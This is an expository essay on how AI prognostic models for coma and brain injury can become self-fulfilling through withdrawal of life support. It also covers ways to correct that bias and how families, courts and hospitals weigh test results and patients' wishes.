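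A model with a respectable AUC can still be wrong about most of the patients it labels high-risk. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026) used first-day data to predict hospital deaths in patients with acute neurological illness. In 5,236 patients from other American hospitals, the AUC was 0.80, but about 70% of the patients labelled high-risk left hospital alive. They conclude that nobody should limit or withdraw treatment based on the model alone.

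### Deaths that follow a decision

Cheng, Ye and Wei also could not tell which patients had died after withdrawal, because the databases did not record it consistently. This is a serious gap because such deaths are the majority in some hospitals. Côte, Turgeon and colleagues (2011) examined the charts of 720 ventilated patients from six Canadian centres in *Factors associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy in severe traumatic brain injury*. Of the 228 who died, 70.2% did so after withdrawal. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* reports a share of 71% in two Dutch trauma centres. At a Norwegian centre, 93% of the patients who died in hospital had a documented decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, according to *Treatment-limiting decisions in patients with severe traumatic brain injury*. Doctors there made 70% of the first such decisions within two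 days of the injury.

A model trained on records of patients who died after treatment was withdrawn learns "died" as the outcome for each of them. No record shows what would have happened with continued treatment, so the model partly learns which patients doctors used to give up on. Doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment depend on more than the injury. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies and found that older patients were consistently more likely to have treatment withdrawn. In one of the studies, age predicted early withdrawal better than the severity of the injury. Most American studies that examined race found withdrawal more common among white patients, and several found that it varied with insurance. The neurosurgeon John Kanter told UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital group where he works, that survival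 can depend on which doctor is on call.

Age is a leading input in many prognostic models, including the one by Cheng, Ye and Wei. Older brains recover less well, but some of age's weight in the model may reflect earlier decisions to stop treating older people.

A pessimistic forecast can also do harm before anyone withdraws treatment. *Burying our mistakes* points out that patients whom doctors expect to do badly may not get brain surgery, pressure monitoring or a ventilator. A database that records only withdrawals would miss the deaths that result.

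### Estimating what would have happened

Researchers can estimate how patients who died after treatment was withdrawn would have fared by finding similar patients whose treatment continued. A team from Mass General Brigham did this with data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury (*Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal*, 2024). The team matched 80 of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal to patients with a similar estimated probability of withdrawal. The matching used characteristics such as age and injury severity.

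At six months, 31 of the 56 matched patients with follow-up had died. More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence, defined as GOS-E 4 or higher. If that percentage applies to the 25 known survivors, about eight people, or one in seven of the 56, recovered this much. Among the patients with the highest probability of withdrawal, this level of recovery appeared only at 12 months. Doctors who withdraw treatment in the first week therefore end the lives of some patients who would have regained partial independence, though most of the matched patients died or stayed dependent anyway.

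The estimate may still be too optimistic, because doctors and families know things that the database does not contain, such as a worse examination result that morning. If they withdrew treatment for those reasons, the matched patients were healthier than the patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a Pittsburgh study of more than 500 patients with follow-up extended to two years, reports that more than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months were at least partly independent at two years. In a press release, UPMC suggested that more than one in three critically ill patients could have reached partial independence if treatment had continued. The three-month figure does not support this by itself because it leaves out everyone who died in the first three months, and a family deciding on day three whether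 to continue treatment needs a figure that includes those deaths.

Cardiac arrest allows a better comparison because doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy rarely withdraw treatment. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of them more than 72 hours after the arrest because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers tried to match them with Korean and Italian patients by the number of warning signs from the European guidelines. One such sign is that the cortex does not respond when staff stimulate the nerves at both wrists.

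| | Treatment withdrawn: good outcome | Matched patients, treatment continued: good outcome | Matched patients, treatment continued: survived severely disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more warning signs, Korean match | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more warning signs, Italian match | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korean match | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
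| Any number of signs, Italian match | At most 1 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

No patient with two or more warning signs did well even when treatment continued, so the pessimistic forecast was right for them and not merely self-fulfilling. The good outcomes in the lower rows all came from patients with one sign or none, whose prognosis was uncertain. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18% of these patients might have survived in good condition if their doctors had not withdrawn treatment. The comparison is imperfect because they could match only 60% of the patients to Koreans and 33% to Italians, and hospitals in different countries differ in more than their attitude to withdrawal.

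### A model can become more accurate by doing harm

Training on such deaths biases a model before any hospital uses it. Using the model can then make things worse, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved mathematically. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once staff act on its forecasts, and harmful if outcomes get worse for some group of patients. Their theorem shows that a model can be both. It rests on five assumptions:

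1. The model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature.
2. Before the model arrived, either every patient received the treatment or none did.
3. Afterwards, staff treat only the patients on one side of a fixed threshold, which means one group and not the other.
4. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.
5. Each group contains some patients who recover and some who do not, both before and after.

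Suppose the treatment helps patients with good and poor forecasts alike, but staff give it only to those with a good forecast. The AUC then cannot fall once staff start using the model. If every patient used to receive the treatment, the model harms those with a poor forecast, because staff now withhold a useful treatment from them. The proof does not assume that the model was accurate to begin with.

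Suppose a model gives 100 patients a good forecast, and 60 of them recover. It gives another 100 a poor forecast, and 20 recover. Pairing each of the 80 patients who recovered with each of the 120 who did not gives 9,600 pairs. The patient who recovered has the better forecast in 4,800 of them. The two forecasts are the same in another 4,000, and each of these counts as half. The AUC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or 0.71.

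Now suppose staff withdraw life support from everyone with a poor forecast, and all of them die. Sixty patients recover and 140 do not, which makes 8,400 pairs of a patient who recovered and one who did not. The patient who recovered had the better forecast in 6,000 pairs, and the other 2,400 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (6,000 + 1,200)/8,400, or 0.86.

| Care for the 100 patients with a poor forecast | Recover, good forecast | Recover, poor forecast | Total recoveries | AUC |
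|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for everyone else | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Staff withdraw life support | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Staff add a therapy that works | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would be pleased with the model in the second row, where using it prevented 20 recoveries, and might abandon it in the third, where using it led to 20 additional ones. Strictly, the second row breaks the fifth assumption because nobody in the group recovers, but the AUC would still be 0.85 if one of the 100 did.

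A calibration check after the withdrawals would show a mismatch, because the model still predicts a 20% chance of recovery for a group in which nobody recovers. But staff could easily misread this as a sign that the model is too optimistic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment made no difference. Good calibration at both times is therefore no evidence that the model has helped anyone.

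Retraining the model on recent patients, the usual response to poor calibration, would make the error permanent here. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for transplant patients with severe lung failure. Doctors reserve a form of artificial lung support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the transplant patients go without it and die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. If the lung support later improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

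Intensive care for brain injury does not fit the theorem exactly. Doctors were already withdrawing treatment from some patients before any model existed, which violates the second assumption, and few would follow a forecast automatically. Neither difference is very reassuring. In the example, suppose doctors had always withdrawn support from half of the patients who now get a poor forecast, so that only 10 of the 100 recovered. The model would then have had an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.71 when it was finished, and nothing would have shown that withdrawal had inflated it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to later work both models with many inputs and cases where past treatment varied between patients.

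The theorem's definition of "harmful" includes every lost recovery. But if some of the 20 patients would have recovered only to a state they had firmly rejected, they may have wanted treatment to be withdrawn, which the AUC also doesn't measure.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to delay the prognosis. Under European guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* still recommends that doctors consider EEG from the first hours when they make the later assessment. A program such as DeepCRI, which produces a forecast within 36 hours, could therefore store its result and show it to staff only on the fourth day. The wait needs to be longer after traumatic injuries. Shawn Eagle, who led the Pittsburgh study, says that patients who eventually do well often start to follow commands only after almost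 two weeks.

Waiting alone is not enough, since doctors in the study by Lagebrant and colleagues waited a median of six days. The losses were among patients with fewer than two warning signs, so the better rule is to wait and require strong, independent evidence. The drawback is that some patients may survive with severe disability, which many people would not want. In the same study, this happened to 15% to 25% of the matched patients with two or more signs when treatment continued. Doctors can reduce this risk by agreeing with the family on a date to review the decision.

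Developers could also train and test models in places where life support is rarely withdrawn. This is the most direct way to learn what happens to patients with a poor forecast who stay on it, and the best available check on a claim that a model makes no false pessimistic forecasts. But patients in these places differ from those elsewhere. In the groups that Lagebrant and colleagues compared, 91% of the arrests in the two trials had a presumed cardiac cause, against 65% of the Korean and Italian arrests. A model built on one group would need recalibrating for the other, which requires outcomes that withdrawal has not affected.

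Where doctors often withdraw treatment, statisticians can give less weight to the deaths that follow and more to similar patients whose treatment continued. Suppose ten patients have the same age, injury and scan results, and doctors withdraw treatment from eight. Of the two who stay on support, one recovers. Each of the two counts five times, so the estimate is that five of the ten would have recovered with continued treatment. This is better than recording nine poor outcomes, but it depends heavily on two people. The method also fails if doctors chose the eight for a reason missing from the records, or if they withdraw treatment from every such patient.

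Reweighting requires an estimate of how likely withdrawal was for each patient. In *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy*, Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues set out to predict the decision to withdraw treatment. They expected a hospital's usual withdrawal rate to be one of the strongest influences on it. It is simpler to leave out the affected patients, as Manasova and colleagues did when they predicted improvement in Paris. But the model is then based only on patients whom doctors thought worth treating, so its forecasts may be too optimistic for the rest.

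An ordinary model estimates how likely a patient is to recover under whatever care such patients have usually received. A causal model can instead make a "prediction under intervention", which estimates how likely recovery is if staff continue full treatment for, say, another four weeks. A family needs this second estimate when deciding whether to continue. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally learn from randomised trials, but no ethics committee is likely to approve a trial that withdraws life support at random. The models would have to learn from ordinary records instead, and their predictions would depend on the same assumption as reweighting, that the records contain every important reason for withdrawal.

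None of these methods shows what happens when doctors start using a model. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign hospitals or teams to work with or without the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. In the example above, such a trial would show that 30% of patients recovered with the model and 40% without it, even if the model had a high AUC. Detecting this difference would take about 350 patients in each arm if researchers randomised individuals, and more if they randomised whole hospitals, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are slow and expensive, and that a model may be out of date before the results arrive.

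Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a tool is cheaper but much less reliable. In *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring*, Wieske, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) found that continuous EEG increased the number of cardiac arrest patients whose prognosis doctors predicted correctly, with no visible change in the patients' later care. They acknowledge that self-fulfilling predictions may have influenced the result. A prediction counts as correct even when the patient dies because of it, so the increase does not show that the patients were better off.

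A trial of a prognostic model should count how many patients reach each level of recovery, and record the date of and reason for every withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. Such a trial could show, for example, whether a model led to fewer deaths but more survivors who needed constant care. Whether that result was better would depend on what those patients had wanted.

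## What it means to defer to the family

Whether a recovery is good enough depends on what the patient would have accepted, and usually only relatives can tell doctors that. Relatives have three separate roles, though hospitals often speak simply of deferring to the family. Relatives witness what the patient does, know something of the patient's values, and in some countries have the legal power to decide. A relative may be reliable about the patient's behaviour but not about their values, or the reverse. For example, a brother may know exactly what the patient would have wanted but mistake reflexes for replies.

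### Witness, source of values, decision-maker

| Question about one patient | Best evidence | What relatives can add |
|---|---|---|
| Did her EEG change with the commands? | The recording and the false-call rate of the analysis | Facts that affect the test, such as deafness |
| Does she squeeze a hand when asked? | Repeated trials, with and without the request | Many more hours of observation than staff have |
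| Would she accept a life of constant care? | What she wrote, said and did | Usually most of what anyone knows |
| Who may refuse treatment for her? | The law and any document she signed | A decision, if the law gives them one |

Deferring to relatives on values does not commit doctors to deferring to them on the EEG. The argument has three premises.

1. Doctors should defer to whoever has the better evidence on the question being asked.
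2. Relatives usually have better evidence than doctors about what the patient cared about.
3. That evidence has no bearing on whether the patient's EEG changed with the commands.

Therefore, the reason for deferring to relatives on values is not a reason for deferring to them on the EEG.

A neurologist cannot learn from an EEG whether the patient would accept tube feeding. A wife may have the legal power to refuse treatment for her husband and still be wrong about whether he squeezed her hand. Medical findings, the patient's wishes and legal power are separate matters, which is also a reason to keep a family's values out of a test's settings.

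Relatives have an advantage as witnesses because they spend more time with the patient, but they also see more coincidences. Suppose a man's finger moves by itself about once a minute, and his wife counts any movement in the ten seconds after she asks him to move it as a response. Even if he hears nothing, about 15% of her requests will seem to work, or about three in every 20.

If a relative believes the patient moves a finger when asked, staff can help her check. A nurse signals to the relative, in random order, when to ask for the movement and when to stay silent. A colleague watches the video without sound and notes every movement. If the finger moves clearly more often after requests than after silence, the relative has found a response that the standard examination may have missed.

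Relatives' knowledge of the patient also shapes everyday care. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* (Rodriguez Mateos, Diserens and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten patients in Lausanne whose subtle movements had suggested hidden abilities. Occupational therapists had asked relatives about each patient's work, habits and interests. The answers helped define 33 of 251 rehabilitation goals (13%), mostly personal routines such as shaving or putting on make-up.

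### Substituted judgement and best interests

A relative can decide by substituted judgement, which means trying to choose what the patient would have chosen, or by best interests, which means choosing what does the patient the most good overall. Neither standard allows relatives to choose what they would want for themselves. Suppose a man always said he would refuse tube feeding if he could no longer talk. He is now minimally conscious, seems comfortable and smiles at music. His wife should refuse the feeding under substituted judgement, but she should continue it if best interests meant only comfort and pleasure.

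In the United States, state law sets most of the rules for surrogate decisions. If the patient has not appointed anyone, many states name the relatives who may decide. Surrogates generally choose what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgement) if they know the patient's wishes, and what is in the patient's best interests if they do not. Some states also require strong proof of those wishes. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri could demand clear and convincing evidence that Nancy Cruzan, who was in a vegetative state, would have refused tube feeding.

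How much proof a family needs to end tube feeding can depend on whether the patient is vegetative or minimally conscious. California's Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence in Robert Wendland's case because he was conscious, had left no formal instructions, and had a court-appointed conservator who wanted to end his feeding. The court said its ruling did not affect permanently unconscious patients. In the 1997 case of a woman with dementia known as Edna M.F., Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a guardian could stop tube feeding for someone in a persistent vegetative state if this was in the person's best interests. For anyone else, the guardian needed a clear statement of the person's wishes.

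Under rules like these, if doctors changed a man's diagnosis from vegetative to minimally conscious because of a positive EEG, as the European guideline recommends, his guardian might then need proof of his wishes. But the judges had bedside diagnoses in mind, and it is unclear how a court would treat a response that only a computer can detect.

In England, relatives cannot refuse treatment for an adult unless the patient gave them that power in a formal document. A valid advance refusal by the patient is binding. Otherwise, doctors decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family, and a court decides if the doctors and family cannot agree. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires whoever decides to consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so the English best-interests standard includes much of what Americans call substituted judgement.

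English judges used to give the diagnosis much more weight. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop feeding Anthony Bland, who was in a vegetative state, because the treatment did him no good. In 2011 the judge in the case of M, who was minimally conscious, weighed benefits against burdens. He gave great weight to preserving her life and little to her earlier remarks, which had not been about a condition like hers.

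The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2013, in David James's case, that decision-makers must consider the patient's welfare from the patient's own point of view. In 2016 a judge allowed doctors to stop feeding Paul Briggs, a minimally conscious police officer who might have improved, because Briggs would not have wanted to continue. Since 2018, doctors have not needed a court's approval to stop feeding a patient in a vegetative or minimally conscious state if they follow the law and professional guidance and everyone agrees on what is best for the patient. A brain test is therefore more likely to change a family's legal position in Wisconsin than in England, where the test is one piece of evidence about the patient's life and prospects.

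### How well relatives know the patient's wishes

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which surrogates misidentified the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time. Relatives also tend to overestimate how much they know, according to Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018), reporting on a study of 349 veterans aged 55 or older. A doctor therefore cannot assume that the relative who sounds most certain is right.

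A relative who remembers the patient's words perfectly may still be wrong about what the patient would want, because people change their minds. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only 70% of end-of-life preferences were stable over time among people with advance directives.

These error rates are a reason to ask relatives for evidence before asking them for a decision. They don't justify leaving the question to doctors, who usually know much less about the patient. "What did he say when his uncle was in a nursing home?" is a better question than "What do you want us to do?" because relatives can answer it from memory, and other people may be able to confirm or correct what they remember. The second question leads relatives to say what they themselves want, and makes them feel responsible for the outcome.

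That responsibility can distress them for years. In a 2011 review of 40 studies of surrogates in many kinds of illness, David Wendler and Annette Rid found that making treatment decisions had distressed at least a third of them, often for months. Relatives of patients with disorders of consciousness also face what the therapist Pauline Boss calls "ambiguous loss", grief for someone who is still physically present. *Family caregivers' sense-making of the results of functional neurodiagnostics* (Cruse, Ragazinskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports that many also have money problems and strained relationships.

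### How families and clinicians react to test results

A Columbia University team surveyed 49 surrogates and 85 clinicians of patients who were unconscious after a brain haemorrhage about cognitive motor dissociation. In *Ethical implications of detecting cognitive motor dissociation early after brain injury*, Heinonen, Carmona and colleagues report that 73% of the surrogates and 93% of the clinicians thought this diagnosis would help them decide. AJMC's *Brain Imaging Helpful for Goals of Care Decisions* gives a breakdown from the team's 2023 conference presentation, with a slightly different number of participants.

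| Imagined result | Surrogates | Nurses | Doctors and other senior clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response: more likely to consider withdrawal | 52% | 89% | 82% |
| Response: less likely to consider withdrawal | 54% | 47% | 77% |

Clinicians gave a negative result more weight than it deserves. In Claassen's 2019 study, a negative result lowered the chance of independence a year later only from 19% to 14%. Yet more than four in five clinicians surveyed said it would make them more likely to consider ending life support, though the survey did not ask how much more likely. The surrogates' caution about negative results was closer to the evidence, so explaining the test only to families would leave out the clinicians, who need the explanation most.

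The survey respondents were reacting to imagined results. For *Caregiver reactions to neuroimaging evidence of covert consciousness*, Peterson, Webster and colleagues (2021) studied reactions to real ones. They interviewed 12 caregivers of 11 patients at a Canadian laboratory, and spoke to most of the caregivers both before and after they received the results. Three patients had shown evidence of covert awareness. One father stopped talking to his 36-year-old son as if he were still the teenager who had been injured 17 years earlier, and hoped that new staff would do the same. Mass General Brigham also reports hearing from families that a positive result can change how the clinical team treats the patient.

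No caregiver disputed a positive result, but some disputed a negative one. One wife argued that her own stimulation of her husband, which included smells, was more thorough than the laboratory's tests. Cruse and colleagues interviewed four English relatives and found the same pattern in one, "Anna", who rejected her son's negative first EEG result but accepted the positive second one. Cruse and colleagues also review two other interview studies, with seven and nine relatives, in which people tended to discount disappointing results.

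Anna had some reason to distrust the first result, because negative results are weak evidence. But both results should count, because a relative who discards every negative result and keeps every positive one makes the same mistake as a laboratory that repeats a test until the patient passes.

Cruse and colleagues found that relatives can hope for more than they expect. The other three relatives, two of whom had received negative results, accepted what they had been told and went on hoping. One of them, "Rosa", wanted to "prepare for the worst and hope for the best". A doctor who hears a wife speak of hope should therefore not assume that she has misunderstood the result. The four interview studies included only 32 relatives in total. Many of these relatives had agreed to join research, so they may have been more hopeful or more interested in brain scans than most families.

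### The Beijing score

Families in Beijing were among the first to receive an AI forecast of recovery. *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the model. It used a patient's age, the cause of the injury, the time since it happened and a resting fMRI scan to predict the patient's total CRS-R score at least a year later. The researchers' software selected five of 253 measurements of how activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Patients with a predicted score of 13.9 or higher out of 23 counted as likely to recover consciousness.

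The researchers trained the model on 63 Beijing patients and tested it on two other groups. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Test group | Recovered, as predicted | Did not recover, as predicted | Correct in total | Correct without the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 25 patients | 10 of 12 | 12 of 13 | 22 (88%) | 17 (68%) |
| Guangzhou, 24 patients | 6 of 6 | 15 of 18 | 21 (88%) | 20 (83%) |

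This was a good result for its time, but with 49 patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. The scan helped a lot in Beijing but hardly at all in Guangzhou. "Recovery" included people who could follow commands but could not live independently, and the researchers left out nine patients who had died. Forecasts of exact scores were much less reliable than the yes-or-no forecasts, and explained only 35% of the variation in patients' later scores in the Beijing test group.

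The model became famous because its predictions contradicted those of doctors. *Doctors said the coma patients would never wake. AI said they would*, Chen's report in the South China Morning Post, describes at least seven patients whom doctors had given "no hope" and who woke within a year, as the model had predicted. Doctors had given a 19-year-old man 7 points out of 23, while the model gave him more than 20. A 41-year-old stroke patient got 6 from her doctors and 20.23 from the model.

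The CRS-R measures what a patient can do on the day of the examination, whereas the computer's number was a forecast for a year or more later. These pairs of numbers therefore do not show a disagreement, since a patient can score 7 now and 20 next year. The doctors may well have been pessimistic, but the study compared the model only with other statistical models, not with doctors' forecasts.

The seven patients are probably from the Beijing test group, in which eight vegetative patients recovered and the model correctly identified seven of them. If so, the model made its forecasts after those patients had recovered. The hospital scanned the group in 2012 and 2013, but the model was trained on patients scanned between 2014 and 2016 and followed for at least a year, so it could not have existed when the seven families were waiting for news.

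The hospital later used the score with real families. Quartz's *An algorithm is learning to detect whether patients will wake* reports that by autumn 2018 the team had evaluated more than 300 patients but had not published how accurate the forecasts were in practice. It also describes a 36-year-old man who recovered fully within a year, although both the doctors and the algorithm had predicted no recovery.

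In Business Today's *The Deciding Factor* (2018), one of the project's doctors said that families were told to let the score affect only 20% to 50% of their decision, because the system made mistakes and could assess only the brain, not other things that might happen to the patient. The advice was well meant, but it is unclear how a family should apply it.

Deferring to the family might mean giving them an average of the doctor's and the computer's forecasts. If the doctor gives a 10% chance of recovery and the computer gives 80%, the average is 24% when the computer's forecast has a weight of 20%, and 45% when it has a weight of 50%. A family that would continue treatment only if the chance were above a third would stop under the first weight and continue under the second. However, the computer predicted a score rather than a probability. A predicted score of 20 out of 23 does not mean an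 87% chance of waking, and nobody can average it with a doctor's percentage until someone has counted how many earlier patients with similar scores recovered.

The weight might instead be the score's share among all the family's reasons, including the patient's wishes. But no single range for that share suits every patient. The score should count for nothing if the patient had refused life support under any circumstances, but it might count for more than half for someone who wanted treatment only if he could wake up.

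The advice is also a weak guard against over-reliance. If the doctor has seen the score before giving an opinion, the score influences the family twice, directly and through that opinion. Suppose half of the doctor's opinion comes from the score. A family that weights the score and the doctor's opinion equally is then giving the score a total weight of 75%. If the family gives the score 20% and the doctor's opinion 80%, the score's total weight is still 60%.

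Doctors would protect families better by writing down their own forecast before they see the model's score. They could then tell the family how often the model had been wrong in each direction. In the two test groups, 4 of 20 forecasts of recovery were wrong, as were 2 of 29 forecasts of no recovery. Wrongly forecasting no recovery matters more if the family may stop treatment, because death is irreversible. False optimism also costs families money, because they have to pay the hospital costs that insurance doesn't cover. *Clinical and ethical challenges in decision-making for patients with disorders of consciousness* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that China's public insurance covers 60% to 80% of hospital costs.

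Chen writes that the young man's score of 7 gave his family a legal right to end life support, but Li and colleagues say that mainland China has no law on end-of-life decisions. They surveyed 360 Chinese doctors who treat brain injuries. Of those who correctly diagnosed a patient as vegetative from a description, 47% said they would never limit life-sustaining treatment. A pessimistic score may do less harm in such a setting than in a hospital where doctors often propose withdrawal in the first days.

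### Whether to tell families about uncertain results

Many brain tests for awareness are still experimental, so hospitals have to decide whether to give families the results. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* gives arguments for and against sharing them. Families have an interest in information that bears on the patient's care, they have contributed to the research, and secrecy damages trust. But disclosure can bias the rest of a study, confuse people, and create false hope or false despair.

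Peterson and colleagues would disclose a result if four conditions hold: disclosure does not undermine the study, the result is informative and reliable, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the family has agreed to receive it. They say that their interviews cast doubt on the fear of false hope, which they did not detect in their participants. This is limited reassurance because only three patients had positive results, and the average time since injury was more than five years, so most families were probably not facing an immediate decision about a ventilator. False hope did arise in relatives who had not attended the meeting. One wife reported that her parents-in-law took "brain activity" to mean that her husband would wake up tomorrow.

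The second condition excludes more results than it seems to. A positive result from the EEG analyses that did worst in the audit by Gorenshtein and colleagues might raise the chance that the patient is responding from 15% to only about 23%. A hospital should not present such a result as a discovery. If the family asks for it, staff should still give it and explain why it means so little.

Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by disclosing only positive results. Once families know that researchers call with good news, they will infer from silence that the test was negative, and nobody will be there to explain how little that means. The researchers and the family should therefore agree before the test that the family will hear either every result or none until the study ends. If doctors may withdraw treatment before the study ends, there is a strong case for disclosing every reliable result,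 because the family cannot use a result that arrives after the withdrawal.

The conversation should begin before the test, when staff can ask what the family expects and what each result would change. Afterwards they can go through the result in a fixed order. For a man who showed no response, it might go like this:

1. **What was tested.** "On Tuesday we asked your husband, through headphones, to open and close his hand, and we recorded his brain's electrical signals."
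2. **What was found.** "We did not detect a response."
3. **What it leaves open.** "More than six in ten patients who can follow instructions at the bedside also fail tests like this one. He may be aware, and the test cannot tell us whether he is in pain or whether he will recover."
4. **When it will be repeated.** "We will test him again next Tuesday, if we can reduce his sedation by then, and we will tell you both results. Until then we will talk to him as if he can hear us and treat anything that might hurt."

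The figure in the third step comes from Bodien and colleagues. After a positive result, staff should explain in the third step that a response during one test does not mean that the patient will wake or that he follows every conversation. They should avoid the word "activity", because every living brain has some. One wife in the Canadian study remembered only that "there's activity" and blocked out the rest. A written copy helps relatives who could not attend.

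### When a relative rejects the result

Suppose a mother says that her son squeezes her hand when she asks, and his EEG test is negative. Staff have no good reason to tell her she is wrong, since the test misses most patients who can follow commands. They should watch her try, test her observation by mixing requests and silences in random order, and repeat the bedside examination with her present. If he squeezes just as often when she says nothing, they should tell her this kindly and plainly. Her love for him does not make her a better judge of that comparison, although she may still be right that he is aware.

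The decision is harder when a man's EEG test is positive but his wife says he would want treatment to stop. The result is not grounds for overruling her, because it cannot show what he wanted. But it may change how his earlier statements apply to his condition. If he told her, "Let me go if I'm a vegetable", he was probably imagining a life without awareness, and the doctors now have evidence that he is not in that state. If he said he never wanted to depend on others for washing and feeding, the result makes no difference. If he dreaded being conscious and unable to speak, the result strengthens her case.

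The doctors should repeat the test, look for a way for the patient to answer simple questions, and ask other relatives what he said and when. They should also set a date for the decision, because otherwise a family can keep waiting for a clear answer that no test will provide.

Some relatives accept the test result but doubt the prognosis. *Concerns of surrogate decision makers for acute brain injury patients* (2020) surveyed 1,588 American adults, who imagined deciding for someone with a severe brain injury. Those who worried most about whether the doctors' prognosis was accurate were the most likely to choose life-sustaining treatment, according to Physician's Weekly. But only 31% of them chose it when the expected outcome was severe disability, and 17.5% when it was a vegetative state. A family can therefore doubt the prognosis without wanting treatment regardless of the expected outcome,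 and a second opinion may help such a family more than another explanation of the first.

### When a hospital calls treatment futile

A hospital may want to stop treatment against the family's wishes because an AI model predicts a very poor outcome. Its argument would run as follows:

1. The patient has less than a 1% chance of living independently again.
2. Treatment with so small a chance of that outcome is not worth giving.
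3. A hospital may stop treatment that is not worth giving, even if the family objects.

Therefore, the hospital may stop treatment.

Supporting the first premise takes far more data than most models have. If none of 300 similar patients recovers despite full treatment, researchers can be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is no higher than about 1%. In the internal test of DeepCRI, the cardiac arrest program, none of its 52 forecasts of a poor outcome was wrong, which is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. For the Beijing score, 2 of 29 such forecasts were wrong, and the true error rate could be from about 2% to 22%. Patients who died because doctors stopped treatment do not count towards the 300, since nobody knows whether they would have recovered.

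More data cannot establish the second premise, because it is a value judgement. Treatment can be worthwhile for a man who would have been content to sit in the garden with his grandchildren, even if he never lives independently. Britain's Supreme Court similarly held in the James case that treatment need not cure an illness or restore good health to be worth giving, and that recovery can mean a quality of life the patient would regard as worthwhile. Prince and colleagues add that doctors sometimes call treatment futile when the real reason is its cost. Cost can be a legitimate reason in a public health system, but the hospital should then give cost as the reason, rather than a forecast, and apply the same rule to everyone.

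Whether the third premise is true depends on where the patient is treated. The American Medical Association recommends that, before stopping treatment, a hospital take a series of steps to resolve the dispute, then consult an ethics committee and try to transfer the patient. Texas lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, according to Prince and colleagues, doctors may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and the surrogate or an independent board has the final say. Critics object that ethics committees merely pass the decision from one group of doctors to another. The same objection would apply to a hospital that relied on its own software.

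Prince and colleagues think AI could help in such disputes if properly regulated, for example by listing the facts the family and doctors disagree on. This is a sensible use because some disputes come from misunderstanding. But the family also needs to see the model's definition of a good outcome, its error rate in patients who stayed on treatment, and a review by someone the hospital does not employ. If the hospital cannot supply these, it should not use the forecast to override the family.

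### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

Since relatives are often wrong about a patient's wishes, some philosophers and doctors have proposed using a computer to predict them. The original proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use the choices of people of similar age, sex and background to estimate what a patient would choose. Critics object that this treats the patient as a member of a group. If a woman disagreed with most people like her, the predictor would give their preference instead of hers.

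Brian Earp and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the futility article, have proposed a personalised version. It would learn from material by or about the patient, possibly including how much weight the patient would give to relatives, doctors and the computer itself. In 2026, Prince and colleagues still described it as hypothetical, and would use it only when the patient can no longer decide.

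Researchers could test such a program on healthy volunteers by comparing its predictions with their answers, but success would not show that it works for patients with disorders of consciousness. Few people have written about being aware but unable to respond, so its predictions would have to be based on remarks about other conditions. Its data would also come from before the injury. If only about 70% of preferences stay the same, a program that reproduced every past answer might still be wrong about three in ten current preferences.

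A prediction could be useful as a second opinion. Suppose the surrogate and the program are each right 67% of the time about a yes-or-no choice, both answers are equally common, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 80% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the prediction gives no reason to favor either answer. If the program had learned from the patient's messages to that same surrogate, their errors would probably overlap, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

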